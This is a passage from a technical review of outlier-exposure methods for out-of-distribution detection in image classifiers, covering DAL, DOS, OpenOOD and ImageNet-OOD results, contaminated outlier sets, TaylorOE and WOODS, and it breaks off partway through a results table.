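Risk here means the expected loss on known inputs plus α times the expected loss on outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the collected outliers and the real ones. L limits how fast the loss can change as an outlier moves, and the proof assumes that such a limit exists and that the losses are bounded. For DAL, the bound becomes:

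risk in use ≤ lowest achievable risk against the worst distribution in the ball + α × L × max(W − ρ, 0) + sampling error

If α = 1, L = 0.1 and W = 8, OE's distance term is 0.8. A ball of radius 5 reduces it to 0.3, and a ball of radius 10 reduces it to 0.

The first term rises in exchange, because the network now has to handle harder outliers. Moving outliers by an average of ρ can raise their loss by at most L × ρ, which is 0.5 for a radius of 5. In the worst case, DAL's bound is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 above OE's first term, which equals OE's bound. DAL's bound is lower if the loss rises by less than this maximum. A radius of 10 allows an increase of up to 1.0, so a ball larger than necessary can make the guarantee worse.

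If the real outliers lie outside the ball, the leftover term grows with their distance from it. With W = 30 and a radius of 5, the term is 2.5, compared with 3.0 for OE. Once the term exceeds the largest possible loss, the bound gives no information. Nobody can calculate W without a sample of the real outliers, so a designer can't tell from the theory whether the ball is large enough.

Even if the distribution of real outliers lies inside the ball, a detector can still miss some of them, because the guarantee covers only their average loss. Suppose one real outlier in a hundred is 50 units from anything collected and the rest match the collected set exactly. W is then only 0.5, and a detector could miss the rare kind every time and still have a low average loss.

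Searching over all distributions in the ball is impossible in practice, so Wang and colleagues use an equivalent problem that treats each outlier separately. They shift its feature vector by p, choosing p to maximise

OE loss at the shifted features − γ × (size of p)

The size of p is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The search starts from a tiny random shift and takes ten gradient ascent steps. If the average shift exceeds ρ, the algorithm raises γ to penalize shifts more heavily, and if it is below ρ, the algorithm lowers γ. The network then trains on the shifted features with the usual uniform target. Since the OE loss is high where the network is confident, the search tends to move outliers towards the known classes.

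With 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers, DAL lowered the average FPR95 (the share of test outliers accepted) on CIFAR-10 from 4.7% to 2.7%. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was much larger.

| Test outliers for CIFAR-100 | OE | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 46.7% | 19.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 48.0% | 26.1% |
| Textures | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 54.3% | 49.4% |
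| Average | 43.1% | 29.7% |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from house numbers and iSUN. None of these test sets is as close to the known classes as an unseen bird is to familiar birds. Wang and colleagues also tested harder outliers, using CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, but AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%. DAL therefore helped at the strict threshold but did not make the two datasets much easier to separate overall.

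Wang and colleagues set the radius to 10 for both CIFAR datasets, after tuning it on validation outliers taken from the auxiliary collection. These outliers come from the centre of the ball, so they can't be used to measure how far away real outliers are. Training could fail when they used large search steps with a radius of 100, but a smaller radius such as 0.5 avoided the problem.

DivOE, another 2023 method, also extrapolates beyond the collected outliers. It adjusts some of them over several steps to make them harder for the current network, then trains the network on both the adjusted and original outliers.

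### Choosing from a larger pool

A designer sometimes has more outliers than training can use. *DOS* addresses this with diverse outlier sampling. Choosing only the outliers that the network finds hardest can produce many examples of the same kind. When the researchers sorted a pool of outliers into six clusters by their features, this greedy rule drew nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another.

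They then compared a training set taken from a single cluster with one of equal size spread evenly over all six. The evenly spread set gave a much lower FPR95. Because the sets were the same size, this is cleaner evidence that variety helps than the 2018 experiment with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes.

At each training step, the DOS method takes a group of candidate outliers and rescales their feature vectors to length one, so that long vectors don't dominate the clustering. It then sorts the candidates into as many clusters as there are places in the batch, 64 in these experiments, and keeps the hardest outlier from each. The classifier has an extra "none" class for outliers, and the hardest outlier in a cluster is the one with the lowest predicted probability for that class. Clustering takes 12% of the time for each step.

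The table gives the average FPR95 over six test sets with CIFAR-100 as the known data. One outlier pool has 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the other is a shrunken version of ImageNet.

| Training target for outliers | Choice of outliers | Tiny Images pool | ImageNet pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (OE) | Random | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| "None" class | Random | 39.9% | 7.6% |
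| "None" class | Hardest | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| "None" class | Hardest in each cluster (DOS) | 24.4% | 3.2% |

The headline improvement in *DOS*, 25.8 points, is over the greedy rule, which did worse than random choice. Over random choice with the same training target, the improvement is 15.5 points, which is still large. But with the Tiny Images pool, DOS did worse than OE on Places365, wrongly accepting 59.6% of the scenes compared with 54.7% for OE.

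The choice of pool had an even larger effect than the choice of outliers within it. Ordinary OE with the ImageNet pool had an FPR95 of 10.0%, less than half that of DOS with the Tiny Images pool. Part of the difference may come from a shortcut, since two of the test sets consist of shrunken scenes and the ImageNet pictures are shrunken too. OE accepted almost half of those scenes after training with the Tiny Images pool and none after training with the ImageNet pool. On the other four test sets, OE with the ImageNet pool still had a clear advantage, averaging 15.0% compared with 31.9% for DOS with the Tiny Images pool.

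What the outlier images show and how closely their style matches the test images probably matter more than how many there are. *DOS* attributes the weaker results with Tiny Images to the small size of that pool, but other evidence makes this doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues cut their web collection to 50,000 images with negligible loss in performance. In a *DOS* experiment with ten ImageNet classes as the known data and the other 990 as outliers, using a quarter of the pool raised FPR95 only from 20.7% to 22.0%.

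Careful outlier selection also matters less when the network has better features. In the ten-class experiment, the researchers replaced the network with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very broad set of images and captions. After fine-tuning with outliers, FPR95 was 4.1% for OE and 3.4% for DOS, so the selection method made little difference. The outliers were still useful, because the best detector without auxiliary outliers had an FPR95 of 9.5%.

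### Inputs that altering the set can't supply

In a linear blend, every pixel lies between the corresponding pixels of the two source images, so blending ordinary photographs cannot produce the all-black picture from a covered lens or noise made only of extreme pixel values. Blending also reduces contrast. A 50/50 blend of two unrelated images with equal pixel variance has half that variance.

Cutting and pasting preserves contrast and can create combinations that neither source contains. Joining the front of one known car to the back of another might produce something like an unseen model, which may be why cutting known images together gained 9.1 points on cars. But each part comes from one of the two sources, so cutting and pasting can't produce a house number if neither source contains anything like one.

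DAL can push features in any direction, so it isn't limited to the space between existing images. But it searches only for features that make the current network confident, and some of these may not correspond to any real picture. The search also works only on features, so it can't separate an unseen bird from a familiar one with the same features unless training changes how the network computes those features.

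A detector may reject black frames or house numbers anyway, because networks generalise beyond their training outliers. These methods can improve that generalisation, as DAL did for house numbers, but a designer has to test each missing kind of input to find out whether it benefits. For a bird classifier, the designer could instead photograph a few dozen species outside its list and use some as training outliers and others as test outliers. Zhang and colleagues compared MixOE only with methods whose outliers contained no birds, so their results don't show whether blending would still help when the training outliers include such species.

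## Outlier training on ImageNet-sized problems

Much of the evidence for outlier training comes from the CIFAR datasets, which have tiny images and at most a hundred classes. ImageNet-1K has larger images and a thousand classes. On problems closer to the size of ImageNet-1K, outlier training has given small gains in some tests and losses in others.

### OE on CIFAR-10 and on a larger benchmark

In their 2024 comparison of OOD detection with open-set recognition, Wang and colleagues tested OE at both sizes. They scored images mainly with the maximum logit score (MLS), the largest logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (8, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0) both give a top probability of 0.96, but their MLS values are 8 and 4. The difference in MLS is useful because unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and therefore smaller logits.

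A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 was trained with 300,000 random web images as auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure (OE) raised its mean AUROC over six test sets from 94.38% to 98.58%, removing three quarters of the ranking errors. OE also raised the mean over four open-set tests from 90.32% to 93.63%, although AUROC fell from 81.31% to 80.19% on the test that splits the classes of Tiny ImageNet into known and unknown.

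The larger benchmark uses a ResNet-50 and consists of ten tests. Two contain only known classes. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R collects drawings and other artworks of ImageNet objects. The other eight belong to the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which tests for new classes. In ImageNet-SSB, the known classes come from ImageNet-1K and the unknown ones from the rest of ImageNet-21K-P. SSB also divides three specialised collections, of birds, cars and aircraft, into known and unknown classes. Each of these four datasets has an Easy and a Hard set of unknown classes, and the Hard ones resemble the known classes more closely.

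Wang and colleagues tried two auxiliary sets: Places, a large database of scene photographs, and YFCC15M, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The table gives the AUROC with MLS as the score.

| Test | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet-SSB, Easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
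| ImageNet-SSB, Hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, cars and aircraft (mean of six tests) | 86.2% | 81.7% | 73.6% |

Wang and colleagues report overall scores of 82.71% for ordinary training, 78.88% for OE with Places and 71.51% for OE with YFCC15M. The two OE scores don't match the individual results, which average 79.06% and 73.97%. OE scores lower than ordinary training either way, but with YFCC15M the gap is about 9 points using the individual results, instead of 11.

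Most of that loss has little to do with the size of ImageNet. Six of the ten tests use the specialised collections, and the bird collection has only 200 species, as many classes as Tiny ImageNet. These collections are large-scale in image resolution but not in number of classes. The six tests resemble those for which Zhang and colleagues developed MixOE, after finding that OE didn't help a bird classifier recognise unseen birds.

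How to interpret the results of the two tests with altered images depends on what the detector is for. Wang and colleagues count flagging a corrupted photograph or a drawing of a known object as a success, because a classifier is likely to be less accurate on such images. Their example is a car that has to drive at night with a vision system trained on daytime scenes. OpenOOD v1.5 counts the same behaviour as a mistake, so by its standard the fall from 86.7% to 80.5% on ImageNet-R is a small improvement.

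This leaves ImageNet-SSB as the only test of new classes for an ImageNet classifier. OE with Places improved results by 2.1 points on the Easy classes and 0.5 on the Hard ones, while OE with YFCC15M did some harm. These results depend on the detection score. With an energy score, YFCC15M helped by 1.7 points on the Easy classes and hurt by 0.6 on the Hard ones. With MSP, it lowered the Easy result from 80.2% to 68.4%, which is oddly below the 71.6% for the Hard classes. In most cases, OE changed results by a few points, and whether it helped depended on the outliers and the score.

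### The overlap explanation

Wang and colleagues think OE did well on CIFAR-10 because its auxiliary outliers overlapped with the test outliers in the network's feature space, and did badly on the larger benchmark because Places and YFCC15M didn't resemble its test images. They looked for this overlap in several ways.

In a plot of each image's strongest activation in the network's last layer, the 300,000 web images covered much the same range as the CIFAR-10 test outliers. In the large-scale tests, Places and YFCC15M were less similar to the outliers.

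They also searched the known and auxiliary images together for those most similar to each test outlier. In the small-scale tests, the nearest neighbours were auxiliary images, which is desirable because the network had learned to be unsure about those. In the large-scale tests, the nearest neighbours were often known images.

Finally, they measured the distance between whole datasets. They rescaled the feature vectors to length one and computed

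distance = average over test outliers of the mean distance to the K nearest auxiliary images

Suppose K = 2 and there are two test outliers. If one lies 0.2 and 0.4 from its nearest auxiliary images and the other lies 0.6 and 0.8 from its own, the distance is 0.5. A second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the two sets as wholes:

MMD² = average similarity within the test outliers + average similarity within the auxiliary outliers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

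If the averages within the sets are 0.8 and 0.6 and the average between the sets is 0.5, the result is 0.4. If the average between the sets rises to 0.7, the result is 0. By both measures, detection was worse where the auxiliary outliers were further from the test outliers, in both the small-scale and large-scale tests.

This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. The neighbour search used networks already trained with OE. Such a network learns to treat auxiliary outliers alike, so any test outlier it rejects will tend to be close to them. The closeness could therefore be a result of good detection rather than its cause. The distance measurements avoid this problem if the features come from a network that was not trained on the auxiliary outliers.

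Test sets also differ in how hard they are for any detector. The distance formula leaves out how close a test outlier is to the known images, which matters at least as much. Plotting OE's gain over ordinary training against distance would partly correct for these differences, because it would compare the two methods on the same test set.

Wang and colleagues report a more controlled experiment in an appendix. They kept CIFAR-10 as the known data and replaced the 300,000 web images with YFCC15M.

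| Test outliers for CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | OE with 300,000 web images | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Places365 | 91.6% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 96.1% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| iSUN | 95.5% | 98.6% | 94.6% |
| Mean of the four open-set tests | 90.3% | 93.6% | 88.6% |

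The choice of outliers clearly made the difference here, at least if nothing else in the training changed. YFCC15M still gave three quarters of the improvement on the six OOD sets, although it did very badly on the larger benchmark. On the open-set tests, detection was worse with YFCC15M than with ordinary training, but better with the web images.

The web images had an advantage in those open-set tests. They come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and Zhang and colleagues note that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection. In three of the four tests, the known images, unknown images and auxiliary outliers therefore shared a source and a style, so the network had to tell them apart by content. Shrunken Flickr photographs probably differ from CIFAR images in style. A network could learn to reject them by style alone, which would not help it detect unknown classes that come from CIFAR.

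The two collections differ in size, picture quality and subject matter as well as in closeness to the test outliers. To isolate the effect of closeness, an experimenter could draw two equally large sets from one collection, one close to the outliers and one far from them, and train a detector with each.

The large-scale result also rests on only two auxiliary collections and one training loss. Flickr users photograph many birds, cars and aircraft, so training on YFCC15M could penalize confidence on known classes. That penalty, rather than overlap, could explain much of the damage. OE's large average gain on Places365 in 2018 showed that it can work with hundreds of known classes and full-sized photographs, though it didn't help detect unseen kinds of scene.

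### Outlier-trained and post-hoc detectors under common rules

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, includes a mid-sized test, ImageNet-200, which uses the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes as auxiliary outliers. The near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images in 980 categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-checked images). The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, images of textures, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method and averaged the results.

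The table compares OE with MSP and with the best post-hoc detector in each column. The best detector varies by column, so a user who had to pick one in advance would usually get somewhat worse results than those shown.

| Known data | Test outliers | MSP | Best post-hoc detector | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
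| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 93.9% | 89.0% |

On near-OOD images, OE was ahead in all three cases, but its gain over MSP shrank from 8.0 points on CIFAR-100 to 1.5 on ImageNet-200. On far-OOD images, OE clearly beat MSP on CIFAR-10 but did worse than MSP on ImageNet-200. The 93.9% far-OOD result on ImageNet-200 is from ASH, which discards most of an ordinary classifier's activations in a late layer before computing the score.

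Other methods that train on outliers did no better on ImageNet-200. MCD, which trains two classifier heads to disagree about outliers, scored 83.6% on near-OOD and 88.9% on far-OOD. UDG, which sorts unlabelled images into groups as it trains, scored 74.3% and 82.1%. Its classification accuracy was only 68.1%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary network. OE lowered accuracy by about half a point.

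RegMixup achieves most of OE's near-OOD gain without an auxiliary outlier dataset. It trains a classifier on blends of known images as well as on the images themselves. With MSP as the score, it reached 84.1% on near-OOD and 90.8% on far-OOD, and it raised classification accuracy to 87.3%. OE scored 0.7 points higher on near-OOD, which is a small improvement given that it used 800 extra classes of images.

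Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers are similar to the training ones, which agrees with the overlap explanation. Their example is CIFAR-100, where the auxiliary images come from the same collection as Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. Later runs by Wan and colleagues showed the same pattern.

ImageNet-200 fits this explanation less well. SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, which also contains the 800 auxiliary classes, so the training and test outliers should look similar. Yet OE gained only 1.5 points on the near-OOD group. This may be because the known images also come from ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the auxiliary and test outliers shared a style that the known images lacked, so the network could reject outliers by their style. With ImageNet-200, it has to recognise unfamiliar objects, which is harder and more useful.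 If this is right, overlap between training and test outliers produces large gains mostly when both differ from the known data in some easily learned way.

Zhang and colleagues ran no outlier-trained detectors on the full ImageNet-1K. They write that it is hard to find training images that don't overlap with the test outliers, and that no method of this kind had succeeded at that scale. The overlap is partly a result of how researchers build test sets. ImageNet-21K is the obvious source of training outliers for ImageNet-1K, but the SSB-hard test set uses 980 of its categories, so anyone who trains on all of ImageNet-21K also trains on those test categories.

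The second reason is now out of date, because RecOE clearly outperformed OE on ImageNet-1K in 2026. But Shen and colleagues tested near-OOD detection on scenery instead of SSB-hard, so their result is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects. A post-hoc detector also did better than RecOE on their far-OOD sets.

On ImageNet-200, OE again did little better than MSP when Wan and colleagues ran it in 2026. *BootOOD* (2025), which introduces a detector trained on synthetic outliers, also includes an ImageNet-200 comparison, but several of its averages match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal place. Its AUROC figures for the RankFeat detector are those Zhang and colleagues give for ImageNet-1K. Such tables probably repeat earlier measurements and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

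### New classes or a new style

If outlier-trained networks can succeed by recognising an unfamiliar style, other detectors might do the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set to check this. Its images show new classes but otherwise look like those of ImageNet-1K.

ImageNet-OOD draws on ImageNet-21K, whose creators gathered images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K. The team behind ImageNet-OOD removed every class that might overlap with a known one, such as "frozen dessert," which includes the known class "ice cream." They removed all living things because ImageNet-21K's category tree is unreliable for them. For instance, it doesn't list cattle under herbivores. They also removed classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of a known class, just as a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles might treat a cat as a kind of dog. They then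 spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight, and 6 more hours on a final check. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Yang and colleagues ran nine post-hoc detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns of the table show how well some of these detectors separated ordinary ImageNet images from OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, and from ImageNet-OOD. The last column replaces the ordinary images with ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artworks of known classes. A detector of new classes should score these as less unusual than the images in ImageNet-OOD.

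| Detector | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MLS | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

On OpenImage-O the newer detectors beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points, but on ImageNet-OOD none of the nine beat it by more than a point. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so between a drawing of a known object and a photograph of an unknown one, the detectors more often treated the drawing as the outlier. This affected MSP the least.

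Drawings might be further from the training images than the new classes are, so Yang and colleagues compared groups of images at similar distances from their nearest ImageNet neighbour, using features from a network that had not been trained on ImageNet. ViM and two other newer detectors still responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. Even a zoom can change ViM's ranking of an image. The classifier recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost complete confidence, and ViM ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After a zoom, the classifier was still 98% confident, but ViM ranked the photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of ImageNet-OOD.

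They also ran seven of the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the detectors should not rate any image as more familiar than another. They scored close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, as expected, but they flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and accepted noisy ones as familiar. Part of a detection score therefore comes from the image statistics and the architecture, not from what the network has learned about its classes.

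ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it can't test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar breed of dog. ImageNet-1K includes over a hundred dog breeds, and users will surely photograph others.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution images in their ImageNet-1K test. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for MSP.

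The detectors in both experiments were trained without auxiliary outliers, and outlier training could change the result in either direction. When the outliers share the style of the known images, the network has to use content to tell them apart. With outliers in another style, it can learn to treat that style as a sign of an outlier, even when the object is familiar. Li and colleagues found signs of the second effect on a small problem. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, using the same outliers that OpenOOD v1.5 supplies, which are related to Tiny ImageNet. On known classes with a changed appearance, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than that of an ordinary classifier.

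Wang and colleagues measure this drawback with outlier-aware accuracy, which counts an accepted image as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, and a rejected image as correct if the classifier would have labelled it wrongly. If a system accepts six images and labels five of them correctly, then rejects four, of which it would have mislabelled three, its outlier-aware accuracy is 8 out of 10. With MLS as the score, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 0.658 for ordinary training and 0.611 for OE with YFCC15M, so a user who cares mainly about correct answers would have been better off without those outliers.

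A fair test of outlier training on ImageNet-OOD would use auxiliary images from ImageNet-21K, excluding the 637 test classes and closely related classes. The known images, training outliers and test outliers would then share a style, so any gain would have to come from recognising unfamiliar objects.

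## Outlier sets that contain known classes, and unsorted deployment data as a substitute

Removing every known class from a large image collection is hard. Web collections are too big to check by hand, and their labels often omit some of the objects in an image. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to train on outlier sets that still contain known classes, including the unsorted images that a deployed classifier receives.

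### What a known class does in an outlier set

Suppose 10% of the outlier set for a CIFAR-10 classifier consists of pictures of the ten known classes. OE trains the network to assign a probability of 100% to "dog" for a dog picture in the labelled data, but 10% to every class for a similar picture in the outlier set. If the network can't distinguish which set a picture came from, it learns to predict probabilities between these two targets.

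OE gives the outlier penalty a weight of 0.5, and a tenth of the penalty falls on known classes, so their share has a weight of c = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. For a known image, the network then minimises

−log p(correct class) + c × H(U; p)

With K classes, the minimum is at p(correct class) = (1 + c/K) / (1 + c), which is about 96% for K = 10 and c = 0.05. The model still assigns real outliers a probability of 10% for each class, so the two groups remain far apart. This assumes that the unwanted images are spread evenly over the known classes. If they are all trucks, the truck class has the same total penalty but only a tenth of the labelled data, so c rises to 0.5 for trucks and the best probability for a truck falls to 70%.

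### 80 Million Tiny Images and its replacement

The outlier set in the original OE experiments had this problem. It came from *80 million tiny images*, for which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman collected 79,302,017 loosely labelled pictures by searching the internet for 75,062 English nouns. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the pictures that appear in the CIFAR datasets, but other photographs of dogs and trucks presumably stayed in. The known classes were probably a small share of the total, because the searches covered so many nouns.

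The collection was withdrawn for a different reason, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane objected to its offensive categories in a June 2020 audit, *Large image datasets* (2020). VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set due to racist* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur and that some pornographic pictures had been taken without consent. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took the collection offline and apologised in a letter published on Monday 29 June (date inferred from Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content*, 2020). They attributed the problem partly to automated collection, and said that the images were too numerous and too small for people to inspect them all reliably. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

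Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images instead in *Outlier Exposure*, the code repository for their paper. They removed images that belong to CIFAR classes, not only the images in CIFAR itself. They also removed images with divisive metadata and images that belong to the classes of Places or LSUN, which often supply test outliers. Many later experiments use this subset, although its images still come from the withdrawn collection. The full collection is also still available. The pytorch-ood library's documentation, *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, describes it as a common source of training outliers and links to a copy.

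### Known objects in ImageNet's test outliers

Contamination is easier to measure in test sets, which are smaller. *In or Out?* examined 400 random images from each of a dozen outlier sets that others had used to test ImageNet-1K detectors. The study counted an image as in-distribution if it showed any object from the thousand known classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| Test outlier set | Images with a known object |
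|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from a class that overlaps with a known one. For instance, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. Other images happen to show a known object, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". Comparing class names can catch the first kind of image but not the second.

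When an outlier image contains a known class, a detector that correctly recognises it as in-distribution is marked wrong. Removing such images from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for a detector based on feature distance. More than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors on Species were images that contained a known object.

This also affects how to read RecOE's FPR95 of 41.2% on SUN and Places. If Shen and colleagues used the same version of Places, and SUN has a similar share of pictures with known objects, then a perfect detector would have accepted more than 41.2% of the pictures, and RecOE must have rejected many that contain objects from known classes.

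The same researchers built a clean test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They checked each candidate class for overlap with the known classes, using dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet-1K has an "orangutan" class, although that class's scientific label refers only to the Bornean species, but accepted the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion, which is a known class. They then inspected every image by hand, with a network's five best guesses displayed to remind them of the thousand classes. They discarded any image in which a known object was even partly visible, along with doubtful cases and images that didn't show the outlier. The remaining images cover 64 classes.

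Few people could clean a training set this way, since checking 300,000 images at ten seconds each would take over 800 hours. Training outliers for ImageNet-1K usually come from ImageNet-21K, and in each of the five test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, between 20% and 53% of the images contained known objects. A training set filtered from ImageNet-21K only by class name is likely to have a similar proportion.

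### Reducing the pull of known images

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, changed the OE penalty so that it tolerates contamination. They model a contaminated set as a mixture:

outlier set = (1 − π) × known images + π × real outliers

Here π is the share of real outliers, so π = 0.9 means that 10% of the images show known classes.

A known image in the outlier set pulls harder on the network than a typical outlier does, because the network is more confident about it. In OE's penalty, −log p becomes very large for the classes that a confident network has ruled out. Fukuda and Aizawa replace −log p with the first t terms of its Taylor series:

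−log p ≈ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)^t / t

(The paper prints factorials in the denominators. This looks like a misprint, since with factorials the choice of t would hardly matter beyond the first few terms, and in the experiments it mattered well beyond that.)

The full series grows without limit as p approaches zero, but with t = 30 the shortened one can't exceed about 4.0. Suppose a ten-class network gives an image of a dog a probability of 0.9991 for "dog" and 0.0001 for each other class. Under OE, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the top logit is 0.90. Under TaylorOE with t = 30, it is 0.003, so the image has almost no effect on training. For an outlier with a probability of 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the others, the derivative falls only from 0.45 to 0.34.

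But the new penalty depends only on the network's confidence. If the network is just as confident that a stroller is a motorcycle, TaylorOE ignores the stroller too, although outlier training should correct that kind of mistake. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect something like this happens when they combine TaylorOE with DivOE, which deliberately makes outliers harder. The combination gave no consistent improvement over TaylorOE alone.

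They tested the method by mixing half of the CIFAR training images into the 300,000-image set. The table gives the average FPR95 over six test sets. Without outlier training, the same kind of network had an FPR95 of 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Known images in the outlier set | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 41.5% |
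| 10% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 50.5% | 42.1% |
| 25% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 57.8% | 42.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 11.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% |

Contamination of 10% barely hurts ordinary OE, as expected from the earlier calculation. Even at 50%, OE is much better than no outlier training. OE becomes harmful only on CIFAR-100, when 90% or more of the outlier images belong to known classes. So light contamination isn't a strong reason to avoid web collections, at least when it is spread evenly over the classes, as it was here.

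Part of the decline at the bottom of the table may come from a shortage of real outliers. Fukuda and Aizawa kept the batch size at 128, so at 95% contamination each training step included only about six. A control run with six clean outliers per step would show how much of the damage comes from the known images. Tolerance of contamination doesn't account for all of TaylorOE's lead on CIFAR-100, since it is already 8.7 points ahead with a clean set.

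The method also needs a suitable t. On CIFAR-10, the best value was 20 with 90% known images and 30 with 50%. On CIFAR-100, it was 300, the largest value tried. A user who doesn't know how contaminated the outlier set is would need labelled outliers to choose t.

### Learning from what a deployed classifier receives

If a detector can learn from a set that is 90% known images, the designer may not need to collect outliers, because a classifier in use already receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) proposed training on this unlabelled stream. Fukuda and Aizawa took their mixture model from the paper's method, WOODS ("Wild OOD detection sans Supervision").

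Ideally, training would minimise the share of outliers that the detector accepts, provided that the detector flags at most a share α of known images and the classification error stays below τ. The outliers in the stream are unlabelled, so WOODS instead minimises the share of the *whole stream* that the detector accepts, with the same limits.

For example, if a stream contains 900 known images and 100 outliers, and α = 5%, the detector can reject at most 45 of the known images. It can reduce the number it accepts further only by rejecting outliers. It therefore reaches the minimum of 855 accepted images only when it rejects all 100 outliers.

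A network can't learn directly from counts like these, so WOODS uses a smooth approximation. It computes each image's energy, −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)), which tends to be low for familiar images, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Training then goes as follows:

1. Start from the deployed classifier. Set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the classifier's current loss.
2. In each step, draw a batch from the stream and a batch of labelled known images. Adjust the network to accept less of the stream, with an added penalty for exceeding either limit.
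3. After each pass through the data, raise the penalty on any limit that the network still exceeds.
4. If the excess is more than 0.05, also multiply the penalty's strength β by 1.1 or 1.5.

The penalty comes from the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. If u is the amount by which the network exceeds a limit and v is the multiplier raised in step 3, the penalty is v × u + β × u²/2. Its slope is v + βu, so the penalty rises faster as the excess grows. Where the slope would be negative, the method keeps the penalty constant, so moving further inside a limit doesn't reduce it. OE instead gives its penalty a fixed weight, regardless of how the network performs on the known images.

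Katz-Samuels and colleagues simulated the stream by mixing half of the CIFAR training images with various outliers. The table shows the share of outliers accepted when CIFAR-100 was the known data and outliers made up 10% of the stream. In the third column, the stream's outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, and in the last column, they came from the 300,000 web images.

| Test outliers | Energy score, no stream | WOODS, same outliers in stream | WOODS, web images in stream |
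|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
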